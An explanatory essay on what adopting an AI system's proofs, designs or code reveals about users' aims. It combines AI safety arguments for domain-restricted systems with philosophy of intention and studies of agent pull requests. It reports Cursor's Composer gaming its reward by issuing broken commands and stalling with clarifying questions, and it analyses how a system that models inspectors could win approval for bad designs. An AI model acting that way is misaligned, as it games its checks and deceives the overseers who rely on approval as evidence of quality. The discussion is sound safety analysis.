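# What choosing an AI system's proofs, designs and code reveals about human aims

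## Why it matters what the choice of an AI output reveals

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce mathematical proofs, engineering designs and computer code, and people decide which of these outputs to adopt, or put into use. Like a purchase, an adoption is evidence about the person who makes it. An engineer who adopts the lightest of four brackets probably wanted low weight. The choice is also some evidence about the machine the bracket will go into and why anybody wants that machine, but it is much harder to say how much.

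How much a user's choice of output reveals matters for a proposal in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Some researchers want systems that are expert in technical subjects but know as little as possible about people. Users would still choose among such a system's outputs, and if the system or a later version learned from those choices, it would learn something about people.

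### Systems that do not model people

A human model is anything in an AI system that represents or predicts human behaviour, judgement or preferences. Some developers build one on purpose. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models that learn from people's responses in published psychology experiments to predict what people will choose in laboratory tasks. A human model can also arise unintentionally, because text and video made by people contain a lot of evidence about them.

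Domain restriction means confining an AI system's training, inputs and outputs to a technical field such as mathematics or physics, so that it doesn't need to model humans. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an early version of the idea, in which an AI understands objects and technology extremely well but models minds only in limited, approved ways. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, discuss a looser form, in which developers train a system on a limited dataset for one task and let it act only in that specialism. They expect this to reduce the risk of losing control of the system but not eliminate it. Developers can also filter a general system's training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, though it is costly,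 makes errors and can damage data quality.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) set out the case for doing without human models, and their main argument is about checking an AI system's output. They imagine a powerful AI system that designs mass transit for a new city. Before anyone lays track, people test the system on data from made-up cities, then from stranger ones, and inspect the designs, which look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the inspectors should go ahead depends a good deal on whether the system models humans. A system that models only transit has few ways to make a design look good other than making it good, but one that also models what inspectors approve of can tailor the design to win their approval, which is their only means of checking it.

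Suppose, for illustration, that half of a system's designs are good and that every good design passes inspection. If the system has no information about the inspectors, perhaps one bad design in ten also passes. About 91% of the approved designs are then good (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05)). If the system models the inspectors and gets eight bad designs in ten past them, the share falls to about 56% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4)). The inspectors do the same work in both cases, but in the second their approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good.

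The same problem affects outside testing. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) suggests that an independent safety institution could keep precise models of humans private and use them to simulate how a company's system would treat people. If the models leaked, companies could tune their systems to pass the test without making them safer more generally.

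Manipulation is the other large worry. A system with a good psychological model of people can far more easily hide its activity from them or talk them into things, and Kumar and Garrabrant regard a system that models humans accurately as only a small design change away from one that manipulates them. That makes ordinary programming mistakes more dangerous. If a bug flips the sign of a system's objective, it is better for the objective to concern puzzles than human preferences. *HumanLLM* (2026), a project that trains language models to reproduce human psychological patterns such as obedience to authority, includes a similar warning that its own models have more capacity for social engineering if they simulate these patterns faithfully. This is a fairly safe inference from what the models learn.

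Restriction might also make monitoring simpler. A monitor for a physics system could flag any reasoning about people. If a system has to reason about people to do its job, the monitor must distinguish innocent reasoning from manipulative reasoning, which is much harder.

None of this is decisive, and Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim it is. Useful tasks are hard to specify without drawing on human preferences, and even abstract puzzles reveal a little about the people who set them. A commenter on the Arbital entry doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety, and argued that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way. This last objection seems right against relying on restriction alone, but it is weaker against restriction as one precaution among several. By the entry's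 own account, most of the other safety work would still need doing.

### How choices reach a system

Suppose developers accept the drawbacks of a restricted system and build one. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof, can reject invalid proofs without human judgement. But it cannot determine which of three valid proofs a team would rather build on, so somebody has to choose. If the system never changes and keeps no record, it learns nothing from the choice, although an observer might. Information about people reaches the system when the choice feeds back into it through training, a stored record, or the developers.

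Companies already routinely train coding assistants on which outputs users accept or reject. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train models on individual users' interactions with Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. The data it may collect include the outputs that users accepted or modified, their ratings, their file names and how they move around a project.

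Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs a faster loop. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company gives users a version of its Composer model, converts their responses into scores, adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise those scores, then tests and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours. In one comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues want real users because people are harder to simulate than computers. The training is meant to bring in information about people, which domain restriction tries to leave out.

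The loop also taught Composer behaviors nobody wanted. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor caught and corrected both problems. Both are small examples of the gap between earning approval and doing good work, as in the transit example.

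A developer's choice to accept or reject a code suggestion can reveal something about the developer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that personal coding habits and project preferences help to distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones, as do properties of the code and the programming environment. The paper also builds a filter that predicts acceptance before the developer sees the suggestion. Because the filter predicts human judgement, it is a human model, and its data come only from technical work.

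An AI system can use a stored record of someone's preferences without being retrained. GitHub announced in *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) that Copilot can keep a user's "stated or inferred" preferences and apply them in every project that the user works on. Its examples are how someone likes to describe changes, how they structure a proposed change, and what tone they prefer, all of which concern the manner of the work rather than its purpose. Copilot also stores facts about each project. According to GitHub, it can draw these even from proposed changes that a team turned down and closed without merging into the code, although it uses such a fact only if the current code still supports it. Copilot deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days.

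Developers can carry information about people's choices into an AI system even if it is not trained on those choices and the product has no memory. If inspectors reject a flawed transit design, developers will debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose outputs get past the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it weaker, and less worrying, than optimisation inside the system, but avoiding human models does not remove it. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, likewise treat testing and reworking before release as a form of selection. This selection should favour the behaviour that developers intend, but it can also favour a system that merely does well in their tests if they cannot tell the two apart.

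A commercial example is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote between two anonymous AI responses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many private variants there and publish only the best scorer. The paper reports 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. A company that picks its release this way lets voters' tastes shape the product, even if no variant is trained on the votes.

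The practices of GitHub, Cursor and Meta show that the channels exist and that companies find them worth using. These companies are not trying to keep human models out of their systems. A developer of a restricted system would have to close the channels deliberately, which would make the system less useful.

### A drone and three possible purposes

Suppose a small engineering team uses a restricted AI system for three jobs. The team asks for a stability proof, which shows that certain control equations bring a craft back to level after a disturbance. It also asks for a lightweight frame that will bear certain loads, and for a patch to a device's firmware, or built-in software, because a timing fault makes the motors respond late. For each job, the system offers several outputs, which together form the menu, and the team adopts one. The menu for the frame has four designs, and the team takes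 the lightest.

All three outputs go into a small drone. The team has given the system equations, loads and code, but hasn't told it what the drone is for. The team may want to help farmers raise crop yields by spotting diseased patches early. It may work for a mountain rescue service that looks for injured climbers, or for an agency that watches a border. A team with any of these aims would want a drone that is stable, light and quick to respond, so it could have made the same three choices.

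Four technical terms help in stating what an observer could work out.

A bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. If the team was equally likely to choose any of the four frames, learning which one it took gives two bits, because it takes two halvings to get from four frames to one. In general, a choice among N equally likely options gives log₂ N bits. Identifying which of three equally likely purposes the drone has takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The choice of frame gives more bits than that, but they may all be about weight rather than purpose. We can also compare the channels in bits. Picking one of 27 model variants conveys at most log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits, whereas each of Cursor's training cycles starts from billions of tokens (short pieces of text) of user interaction. Most of those tokens are surely not about anybody's preferences, but together they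 can hold far more information about preferences than the choice of a variant can.

A state is a description of how things stand at one moment, detailed enough to predict what is likely to happen next. "The drone is finished but its firmware still has the fault" is a state in a very simple description of the project.

A reward function formally represents a person's ends by giving each state a number for how good that state is in itself. For the rescue team, the state "injured climber found" might have a reward of 10 and every other state a reward of 0, including the one in which a beautiful drone sits on the bench.

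A value function also gives each state a number, but it counts the state's own reward together with the rewards expected to follow:

V(s) = R(s) + Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

Here R(s) is the reward of state s, P(s′ | s) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. (If a process never ends, the usual formula also shrinks later rewards by a constant factor to keep the total finite.) Suppose the patched drone finds the climber in half of its searches, the faulty one does so in three out of ten, and the process ends after the search. The patched drone then has a value of 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the faulty one has a value of 3. The team has good reason to adopt the patch, although neither drone has any reward of its own.

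The team's choices follow value, but an observer would like to infer reward from them. That inference might stop at low weight and correct code, or it might reach the drone, or even the climber, the crop or the border. Domain restriction might limit how far it goes, since only equations, loads and code ever pass through the system. If so, a restricted system could learn from its users' choices and still know little that would help it manipulate them. If not, the feedback could gradually rebuild the model of humans that the developers worked to leave out.

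## Task criteria, plans and ultimate ends

Suppose that Ana, an engineer on the drone team, approved the firmware patch. If someone asks her why, she may say that the old code made the motors respond late. If they ask why that matters, she may say that late motors make the drone wobble in gusts, which blurs its pictures, and that nobody can spot an injured climber in a blurred picture. An observer who saw only her choice of patch would have to infer the link between the code and the climber without her help.

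### The chain of "why?" questions

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe built a theory of action on questions like these. In *Intention* (1957), she counts an action as intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, where "Why?" asks for a reason for acting rather than evidence or a mere cause. In her best-known example, a man moving his arm up and down is working a pump, and by doing so he is refilling a house's water supply. He knows that somebody has poisoned the source, so he is also poisoning the people inside, who run a murderous state. Anscombe treats these as descriptions of one action, ordered so that each gives the intention behind the action as the previous one describes it.

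Ana's approval that morning was also a single action that fits four descriptions. She was accepting a change to eleven lines of code, and by doing that she was removing a timing fault, making the motors respond on time and getting the drone ready for searches.

Other descriptions also fit it but have no place in the chain. In the extract from Anscombe on *Anscombe's Intention*, a university course page from God and the Good Life, the man's arm casts a shadow that looks like a face, and his pump clicks out a rhythm. If he didn't know he was making the rhythm, the question of why he is making it doesn't apply. Ana's patch may likewise make the firmware file slightly larger without her noticing. It may also drain the battery a little faster, which she knows and puts up with. Someone who adopts an output wants only some of its properties.

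Anscombe adds that a person can't be doing one thing in order to achieve another if she admits that the first won't lead to the second. If Ana believed that the motors themselves caused the delay, she couldn't be adopting the patch in order to fix it. Her choice therefore depends on what she believes as well as what she wants, so an observer who gets her beliefs wrong may also get her plan wrong.

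Millgram (2026) argues in *The Intention of Intention* that the chain also has a limit, because an action extends only as far as the agent has a working sense of how one thing brings about the next. The man at the pump understands how poisoned water removes a government. He hopes a good society will follow but has no working sense of how, so Millgram places the good society beyond a break in the chain. Ana knows how on-time motors steady a drone. If she also hopes the drone will keep young families from leaving the valley, that outcome is probably beyond the break.

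Anscombe thinks that "What for?" stops making sense once someone has said what is desirable about the thing they want. Millgram's example is a person queuing for a roller coaster because it is fun. Fun is what makes the ride worth taking, rather than one more thing to do after it.

Anscombe also rejects Aristotle's argument that a person's actions must all have one final end. Even if every chain of reasons stops somewhere, the chains needn't all stop at the same place, just as rivers don't all have the same mouth. Ana might want climbers found, her daughter happy and her garden in flower without there being one further end that all three serve.

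The chain depends on honest and accurate answers. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, objects that self-deceived people can act intentionally while being wrong about their reasons. This seems right, so Ana's answers are good but not conclusive evidence of her reasons.

### Three levels and some awkward cases

A task criterion is a feature that makes someone prefer one output on a menu to another when the outputs are otherwise alike. A plan is a course of action that includes the task as a step, together with the person's beliefs about how the steps lead to one another. An ultimate end is something the person wants at least partly for its own sake. Ana's task criterion would be that the motors arrive on time, her plan would be to build a drone fit for searches, and her ultimate end would be to keep a climber alive.

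The levels are roles, so one thing can fill several of them. A hobbyist may build a drone because he enjoys building, in which case carrying out the plan is the end. If a mathematician wants a proof to be beautiful for its own sake, the task criterion is also an ultimate end, with no plan in between. Someone choosing among three equally good patches may take the one at the top of the list. Anscombe accepts "for no particular reason" as a proper answer to "Why?", so the choice is still intentional, but no task criterion explains it.

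A harder problem is how finely to divide a goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how anyone could tell from behaviour whether an agent pursues a goal or a slightly more detailed version of it. A mouse runs through a maze towards some cheese. Does it want that piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger? Would it still run if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow? Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong in general, because their own questions suggest experiments, such as swapping the cheese or delaying the meal. But they are right that one run through one maze leaves most of these questions open, and so does one choice of frame. For example, "the lightest" and "the lightest that our workshop can repair" pick out the same frame whenever the workshop can repair all four.

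### Cutting the link

Philosophers usually distinguish ends from means by why a person wants them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls a desire intrinsic if the person wants something at least partly for itself, and instrumental if they want it as a means to something else. One desire can be both, as in the entry's example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

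An instrumental desire normally comes from reasoning. Someone wants an outcome, concludes that some step would make it likelier, and so comes to want the step. In a rational person, the new desire is stronger the more they want the outcome and the more useful the step appears. As a rough formula,

strength of preference for a step = r + Δp × R

where R is how much the person wants the outcome, Δp is how much they think the step raises its probability, and r is how much they want the step for itself. For the rescue team, R is 10 and the patch raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5. If nobody cares about the patch for itself, the preference for it has a strength of 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.

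This suggests testing whether a person still prefers the step once they know it no longer affects the outcome. Suppose the team learns that the faulty drone finds climbers just as often as the patched one, so Δp is zero and only r remains. If Ana no longer cares which version flies, she wanted the patch as a means to better searches. If she would still give up an afternoon to install it, she has some other reason for wanting it.

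That something is harder to identify. Ana may want correct code for its own sake. She may also want the patch because an insurer requires it, or because she will have to maintain the code next year, and we haven't cut either of those links. The test can show that a preference was instrumental if it vanishes when we cut a link, but if the preference survives, we learn only that it didn't depend entirely on that link. To show that Ana wants correct code as an end, we would have to cut every link, including ones we haven't thought of.

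A single adoption doesn't cut any links. The choice of patch fits r = 0 and R = 10, but it also fits r = 2 and R = 0, a team that loves tidy firmware and is indifferent to climbers. (The formal version of this problem replaces r and R with reward functions.)

The test assumes that a means is separate from its end, which isn't always true. If someone keeps their temper because they want to be tolerant, keeping their temper is an instance of tolerance, so there is no link between the two to cut. The Stanford entry calls the desire to keep one's temper in such a case a realizer desire. In *Educational Values*, the American philosopher John Dewey similarly describes school subjects as ingredients of a worthwhile whole rather than subordinate means to it. He thought that pupils should at some point enjoy even arithmetic for its own sake, and that those who never do will also be worse at using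 it.

A proof can be wanted as a means to an end or as part of the end itself. The drone team wants a stability proof as a safeguard, and any valid proof will do. A mathematician who wants to understand why such systems settle down may pick an elegant proof because following it is part of understanding why they do. Asking whether she would still want the proof apart from that understanding is like asking whether someone would want the second movement of a symphony if it weren't part of the symphony.

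Choosing an ingredient of an end can reveal more than choosing a means to it, because the ingredient is already part of what the person wants. A light frame is a means that could serve a farm, a rescue service or a border agency, so choosing it doesn't show which end the person has. When the mathematician passes over a shorter valid proof for one that explains more, her choice may reveal something she wants for its own sake. But an observer has to know that the proof is part of her end, because a textbook author might choose the same proof to sell books.

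### What "deeper" can mean

Calling an ultimate end "deeper" than a task criterion is ambiguous. A preference can be deep because it concerns something further along the causal chain, because it holds across many situations, or because the person would keep it after careful reflection. These properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

Ana wants one particular climber to get home tonight. She wants this for its own sake and would stand by it after any amount of reflection. Yet the wish isn't general at all, since by tomorrow it will be either satisfied or impossible to satisfy.

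Her dislike of long functions in code is almost the reverse, because it is general but not far along the chain or especially stable. It has shaped her choices on every project for ten years. Yet it is about the text on her screen, and she might drop it if someone showed her that long functions cause no more bugs than short ones.

Her colleague Ben wants the drone to win a contract because he would love to embarrass his former employer. His wish concerns something well beyond the code, perhaps beyond the drone, but one honest conversation with a friend might make him ashamed of it. The team's wish for an error-free stability proof, by contrast, is closely tied to the task, and no amount of reflection is likely to change it.

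The safety worry about human models may depend more on how widely a system's model of people generalizes than on how close it comes to their ultimate ends. To get bad designs past transit inspectors, a system would have to predict what they approve of from one design to the next, but it wouldn't need to represent why they want a transit system. The claim that a restricted system can learn only "shallow" preferences could therefore be true of ultimate ends and still give little reassurance about safety.

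### Ends that change or were never there

Dewey doubted the view described so far, that ends underlie people's choices and are there to be discovered. In *Human Nature and Conduct* he argues that ends are foreseen consequences that influence a person's deliberation and finally bring it to a close. They arise within activity, and once reached they become means to whatever comes next, so means and ends form a continuum.

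The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* uses an example to show how aims change. A person eats ice cream out of habit, discovers that it gives her a stomach ache, and considers whether to take pills or switch to a lactose-free brand. She ends up with a new aim, to eat lactose-free ice cream. Something similar could happen to the drone team. It chooses the lightest frame to lengthen flights, finds that the drone can now lift a blanket and a radio, and begins to want a drone that delivers supplies. The system's output helped to create this aim, so the choice of frame can't have revealed it.

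Dewey is persuasive about how aims develop, but means and ends are still distinct at any one time. On the day the team chose the frame, it wanted low weight for the sake of longer flights, and it would have chosen differently if low weight hadn't made flights longer. Dewey's argument does show that anyone who infers people's ends should state when they held them. He also gives observers some encouragement, because he thought the care people take over the means to an end is a better measure of how much they value it than anything they say about it.

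The American psychologist Gordon Allport raised a different difficulty in 1937. He argued that a motive can outlive the purpose it once served, so that a means becomes an end, and he called this functional autonomy. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living may still long for it after he has become rich ashore. A good craftsman may insist on clean work even when neither his pay nor praise depends on it any longer.

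We still need the distinction to say what changed in Allport's cases. But the cases undermine the common assumption that a person has a preference because of what it is good for. Many programmers still keep lines of code to about 80 characters, a limit that goes back to punched cards and early screens. A team that rejects a patch for its long lines almost certainly doesn't use punched cards, and some of its members may simply like the look of narrow code.

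Dewey observed that habits can continue after people have forgotten or rejected the original reason, as with a food taboo that began with a long-past disaster. A habit can therefore pass the cut-link test for a while without being an end, because the person hasn't stopped to think. One way to tell habits from ends is to point out that the reason is gone and see whether the behavior continues. The programmer with a mere habit may drop it and widen the window, whereas Allport's craftsman will keep sanding the back of the drawer.

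Experiments on choice pose the most radical challenge. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar average payoffs, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a poor chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding but reproduced it. Many psychologists now think that people often construct a preference when asked for it instead of recalling one they already had. Ana might choose the lighter of two frames from a menu but give the cheaper one a higher score when she rates them separately. If she constructed her preference each time, neither response reveals a ranking she already had.

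This problem is serious, but it affects some preferences more than others. Ana won't start preferring a patch that crashes the drone because someone changed the format of the question. Construction matters most when people have to trade one good thing against another, such as grams against euros, without a settled rule. Plott later argued that practice and feedback lead people towards stable preferences. If so, an engineer's hundredth choice of frame is better evidence of her preferences than her first. An observer can also compare someone's choices across different formats and trust only what they have in common. Asking people directly about their ultimate ends doesn't avoid the problem, because they may make up an answer on the spot.

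### Agreement without shared ends

Groups make many of the decisions to adopt an output, and their members can agree on the output without agreeing on the task criteria, plans or ultimate ends behind it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. He wanted to explain how law works among people who disagree about basic values. People can support the same rule protecting endangered species, some because they think we have duties to nature, others because those species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant may yield a medicine.

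Sunstein distinguishes agreements of this kind from cases in which people share a principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, everyone may favour liberty, but not everyone opposes a particular regulation. He is mainly interested in agreement on a particular outcome and on a modest reason for it. Two judges can agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense and that it applies to the driver in front of them without much of a theory of punishment. He takes an epigraph from John Stuart Mill, who thought that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends.

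The drone team could easily be like this. Ana wants to save climbers, Ben wants to beat his old employer, and their colleague Chidi wants to send his children to university. All three vote for the lightest frame and give its low weight as their reason. They share a task criterion and probably a plan, but there is no single ultimate end behind the vote for an observer to find.

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) suggests that an argument often won't bring people's ends into the open, because people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. If Ana and Ben fell out over what the drone is for, a sensible chair would steer them back to grams and load limits, and the minutes would record those. Sunstein developed the account for judges, who must decide many cases quickly and go on working together, but he thinks it may extend to workplaces. It probably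 does extend to engineering teams, which face much the same pressures. He also points out that some participants may have no high-level theory at all, in which case they aren't withholding one.

### Choosing for someone else

Ana chose the patch as an employee and doesn't own the drone, so her choice might reveal her own ends, her firm's, or those of the rescue service paying for the work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* quotes Anscombe's example of a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's notes. The man would shop from the list in the same way whether he wrote it or his wife gave it to him, so the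 detective can keep perfect notes and still not know who wanted butter. Similarly, someone who studies a log of adoptions can know exactly what was adopted without knowing who wanted it.

Even when a desire is Ana's own, she may have it for someone else's sake. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, points out that desires differ in what a person wants and for whose sake they want it. A parent can want a child to win a prize for the child's sake or for the parent's own. Ana may want the drone to succeed for the climbers' sake, for the firm's, or for her own, and she would approve the same patch in each case.

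In *Aims in Education*, Dewey writes that where social relationships are unequal, some people's nominal aims are really means to the "more ulterior ends of others". An employee's task criteria can be like this. Even if she applies them carefully, we may learn a good deal about her employer from them and very little about her. Anscombe imagines a man who pumps poisoned water claiming that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. She doubts that a person can settle what he intends just by saying so, but "only doing my job" is a fair description of many employees' reasons for choosing a software patch.

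*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats any individual or group that can set goals as a goal-setter. A group's members may have goals of their own, but the parts of an organisation must be sufficiently aligned with its higher-level goals for the organisation to stay in control. On this view, a firm can certainly have a plan. Whether it wants anything for its own sake is less clear, but the cut-link test gives a workable substitute. If rescue drones stopped making money, a commercial firm would probably drop them, while a mountain charity would look for donors. An organisation's ends may even be easier to observe than an individual's, because organisations write down their purposes and close product lines in public.

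We learn most about whose ends guide a person's choices when those ends conflict. Suppose one patch is cheaper for the firm and another is easier for Ana to maintain. If she takes the cheaper one, she is probably applying the firm's criteria, though she may only be afraid of her manager. If she takes the other, she is giving her own convenience some weight, unless the firm also cares about maintenance.

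The same question arises without an employer when a volunteer reviews code for a shared software project. She may reject a patch she likes because it breaks style rules she voted against. Her decision is good evidence about the rules, some evidence that she wants the project to hold together, and misleading evidence about her taste in code. A coding assistant with a memory, such as Copilot, could mistakenly store a rejection like hers as her own preference instead of a fact about the project.

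## What accepting a proof, design or code patch shows

Suppose Ana is choosing a patch for a drone she flies at weekends, so she has no employer to satisfy and no colleagues to outvote her. If she picks the second of four patches, that still suggests only that she likes it at least as much as the other three. She may think all four are poor, or want a fifth that the system never offered.

If the system offers just one patch, Ana compares it with what she would do otherwise, such as asking again, writing the fix herself or flying with the fault. If she accepts the patch, it has met her threshold, but that threshold changes with her circumstances. An hour before a test flight, she might accept a clumsy patch that she would reject if she had more time.

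### Choices depend on beliefs

Economists have often hoped to work with choices alone. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of demand that starts from what people buy rather than what goes on in their minds, an approach now called revealed preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In one of his examples, Romeo kills himself because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with Juliet, because he thinks he can no longer have that life.

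So the options that matter are the ones a person believes they have. If Ana didn't see the fourth patch because it was below the edge of her screen, she didn't turn it down. And if she takes a patch without knowing that it drains the battery, her choice isn't evidence that she would tolerate the drain.

A belief can also look like a preference. Suppose Ana chooses a readable patch over a terse one. She may like readable code, or she may care only about correctness and trust the readable patch more because she could check it. An observer could apply the cut-link test by showing her convincing evidence that both patches are correct and letting her choose again.

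### How much information one choice carries

If Ana is as likely to accept a patch as to reject it, her decision gives one bit of information, which is the most an accept-or-reject decision can give on average. A choice among eight outputs can give at most three bits on average.

The average is lower when one outcome is more likely than the others. If Ana accepts nine patches in ten, an acceptance gives only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, because it was likely. A rejection gives log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, but happens only one time in ten, so the average is about 0.47 bits.

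The team's choice of the lightest of four frames gave two bits of information, but little of it may concern the drone's purpose. Suppose an observer thinks the drone is equally likely to be for a farm, a rescue service or a border agency. Suppose also that a farm team would choose the lightest frame 50% of the time, a rescue team 60% and a border team 40%. After the choice, the probability of a rescue service rises from 33% to 40%, the farm stays at 33% and the border agency falls to 27%. The observer's uncertainty about the purpose falls from 1.585 bits to 1.566, so the choice gives only about 0.02 bits of information about it.

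The percentages are invented, but they illustrate a general limit. A choice among any number of outputs is evidence about the chooser's purpose only if people with different purposes would choose differently.

### Outputs that meet the requirement equally well

The same reasoning applies to task criteria. If only one of the four frames can bear the load, the team's choice confirms that it wants a frame that bears the load, which it had already told the system. If all four can, the load can't explain the choice, so the team either used another criterion or picked at random.

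Mathematics has many cases like this, because a theorem can have several valid proofs. *Reflecting on beauty* (2024) compares two proofs of Pythagoras' theorem and judges one of them less beautiful. That proof is longer and harder to follow, and it lacks ideas that could help prove anything else. A mathematician who prefers the other proof must want something besides the truth of the theorem, since both proofs establish that. But she might want brevity, clarity or reusable ideas, and her choice alone doesn't show which.

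People also reveal a criterion when they give something up for it. If Ana accepts a readable patch that fails a minor requirement, then readability, or something she associates with it, matters more to her than that requirement. Such cases are rarer because people usually discard outputs that don't meet the requirements before comparing the rest.

Repeated choices help to distinguish a hidden criterion from a random tie-break. Suppose an observer suspects that Ana likes short functions, and the system repeatedly offers her four new patches that work equally well. If she chooses at random, she will take the patch with the shortest functions a quarter of the time. The chance that she does so five times in a row is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024.

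That figure applies only if the observer named the criterion beforehand. Someone who checks a hundred unrelated features after three choices should expect one or two to fit all three by luck, since 100 × (1/4)³ is about 1.6. The system should also shuffle the list of patches, because a person who always takes the top one chooses consistently but has no criterion. And if the patch with the shortest functions always has the fewest lines too, the observer can't tell which feature Ana cares about, however many times she chooses. The observer needs menus in which one patch has the shortest functions and a different one has the fewest lines.

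### Why maintainers close pull requests

Software developers usually propose changes to a shared project through a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge into the code or close. AI coding agents now submit pull requests too, so researchers have a large public record of people accepting and rejecting AI outputs.

Many of the rejections in this record aren't judgements of the code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) started with 9,799 human-reviewed agent pull requests and inspected 717 by hand. They found a clear technical failure, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work, in only 35.7% of the 353 rejected requests. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work, being superseded by a newer change or going inactive. They could find no reason for the remaining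 33.1%.

A maintainer may close a patch as a duplicate even if they think it is excellent. A system that treated every rejection in this sample as a judgment of quality would be wrong about nearly a third of them and might be wrong about another third. The proportions vary by agent. Clear failures account for 47.8% of rejections for OpenAI's Codex but 24.2% for Devin, another coding agent, whose pull requests were more often closed for workflow reasons. Peralta and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the projects in which people use each agent.

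Other studies have found even less explanation. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (McIntosh and Kamei, 2026) found no explicit reviewer feedback in 67.9% of 654 rejected pull requests. Part of the difference is probably because Peralta and colleagues excluded requests that only bots had reviewed. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), a study of 600 rejected requests, the largest group was requests that reviewers abandoned, which were often closed after a long silence or by an automatic rule.

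Some rejections do reflect a preference, but it concerns the code's source, and the same code from a human might have been accepted. McIntosh and Kamei found seven reasons for rejection that occur only with agents' requests, including distrust of AI-generated code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* also describes projects that turned down changes because an agent can't meet their legal requirements, such as signing a contributor's licence agreement.

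Acceptances are just as hard to interpret. Of the 364 merged requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 79.1% had no visible request for changes and no edits by a reviewer. We would expect this if the patches were very good, but also if the reviewers barely looked at them. In a code editor, a programmer may likewise accept a suggestion because one key inserts it and refusing it takes thought. Cursor measures whether an edit stays in the code, which should filter out some of these accidental approvals, but code can also stay because nobody has looked at it again.

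The more revealing cases may be the 28 merges in which reviewers asked the agent for changes and the 28 in which they changed the code themselves. The changes commonly dealt with missing tests, the setup of automatic checks or the project's conventions, rather than with what the code did. An edit can carry far more information than a decision to approve or reject, because it can take almost any form. Comparing the submitted patch with the merged one can often show exactly which criterion the patch failed to meet.

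### Patches that pass their tests

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how maintainers judge patches that have already met a stated requirement. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests for grading solutions. Four maintainers from three of the projects the problems came from reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written each one.

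The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. In some cases the patch didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests had missed. In others the maintainers objected to the code's quality, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's standards. These objections reveal criteria that the tests left out.

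The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, so the figure of one half is out of date. METR also didn't let the models revise their work after feedback, as human contributors normally can. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality. If that shift continues as models improve, people will more often choose among outputs that all work, and their choices will reveal more about their other criteria.

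Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request often check for one particular change rather than for any adequate solution, so a patch can fail them and still solve the problem. METR found this for only one of the 27 problems on which maintainers reviewed failed patches, though the sample is small.

METR also tested how consistent the verdicts were by giving the maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. As a rough illustration, a yes-or-no verdict that was wrong at random 32% of the time would carry at most about 0.1 bits of information about whether a patch was fit to merge, compared with up to one bit for a verdict that was always right.

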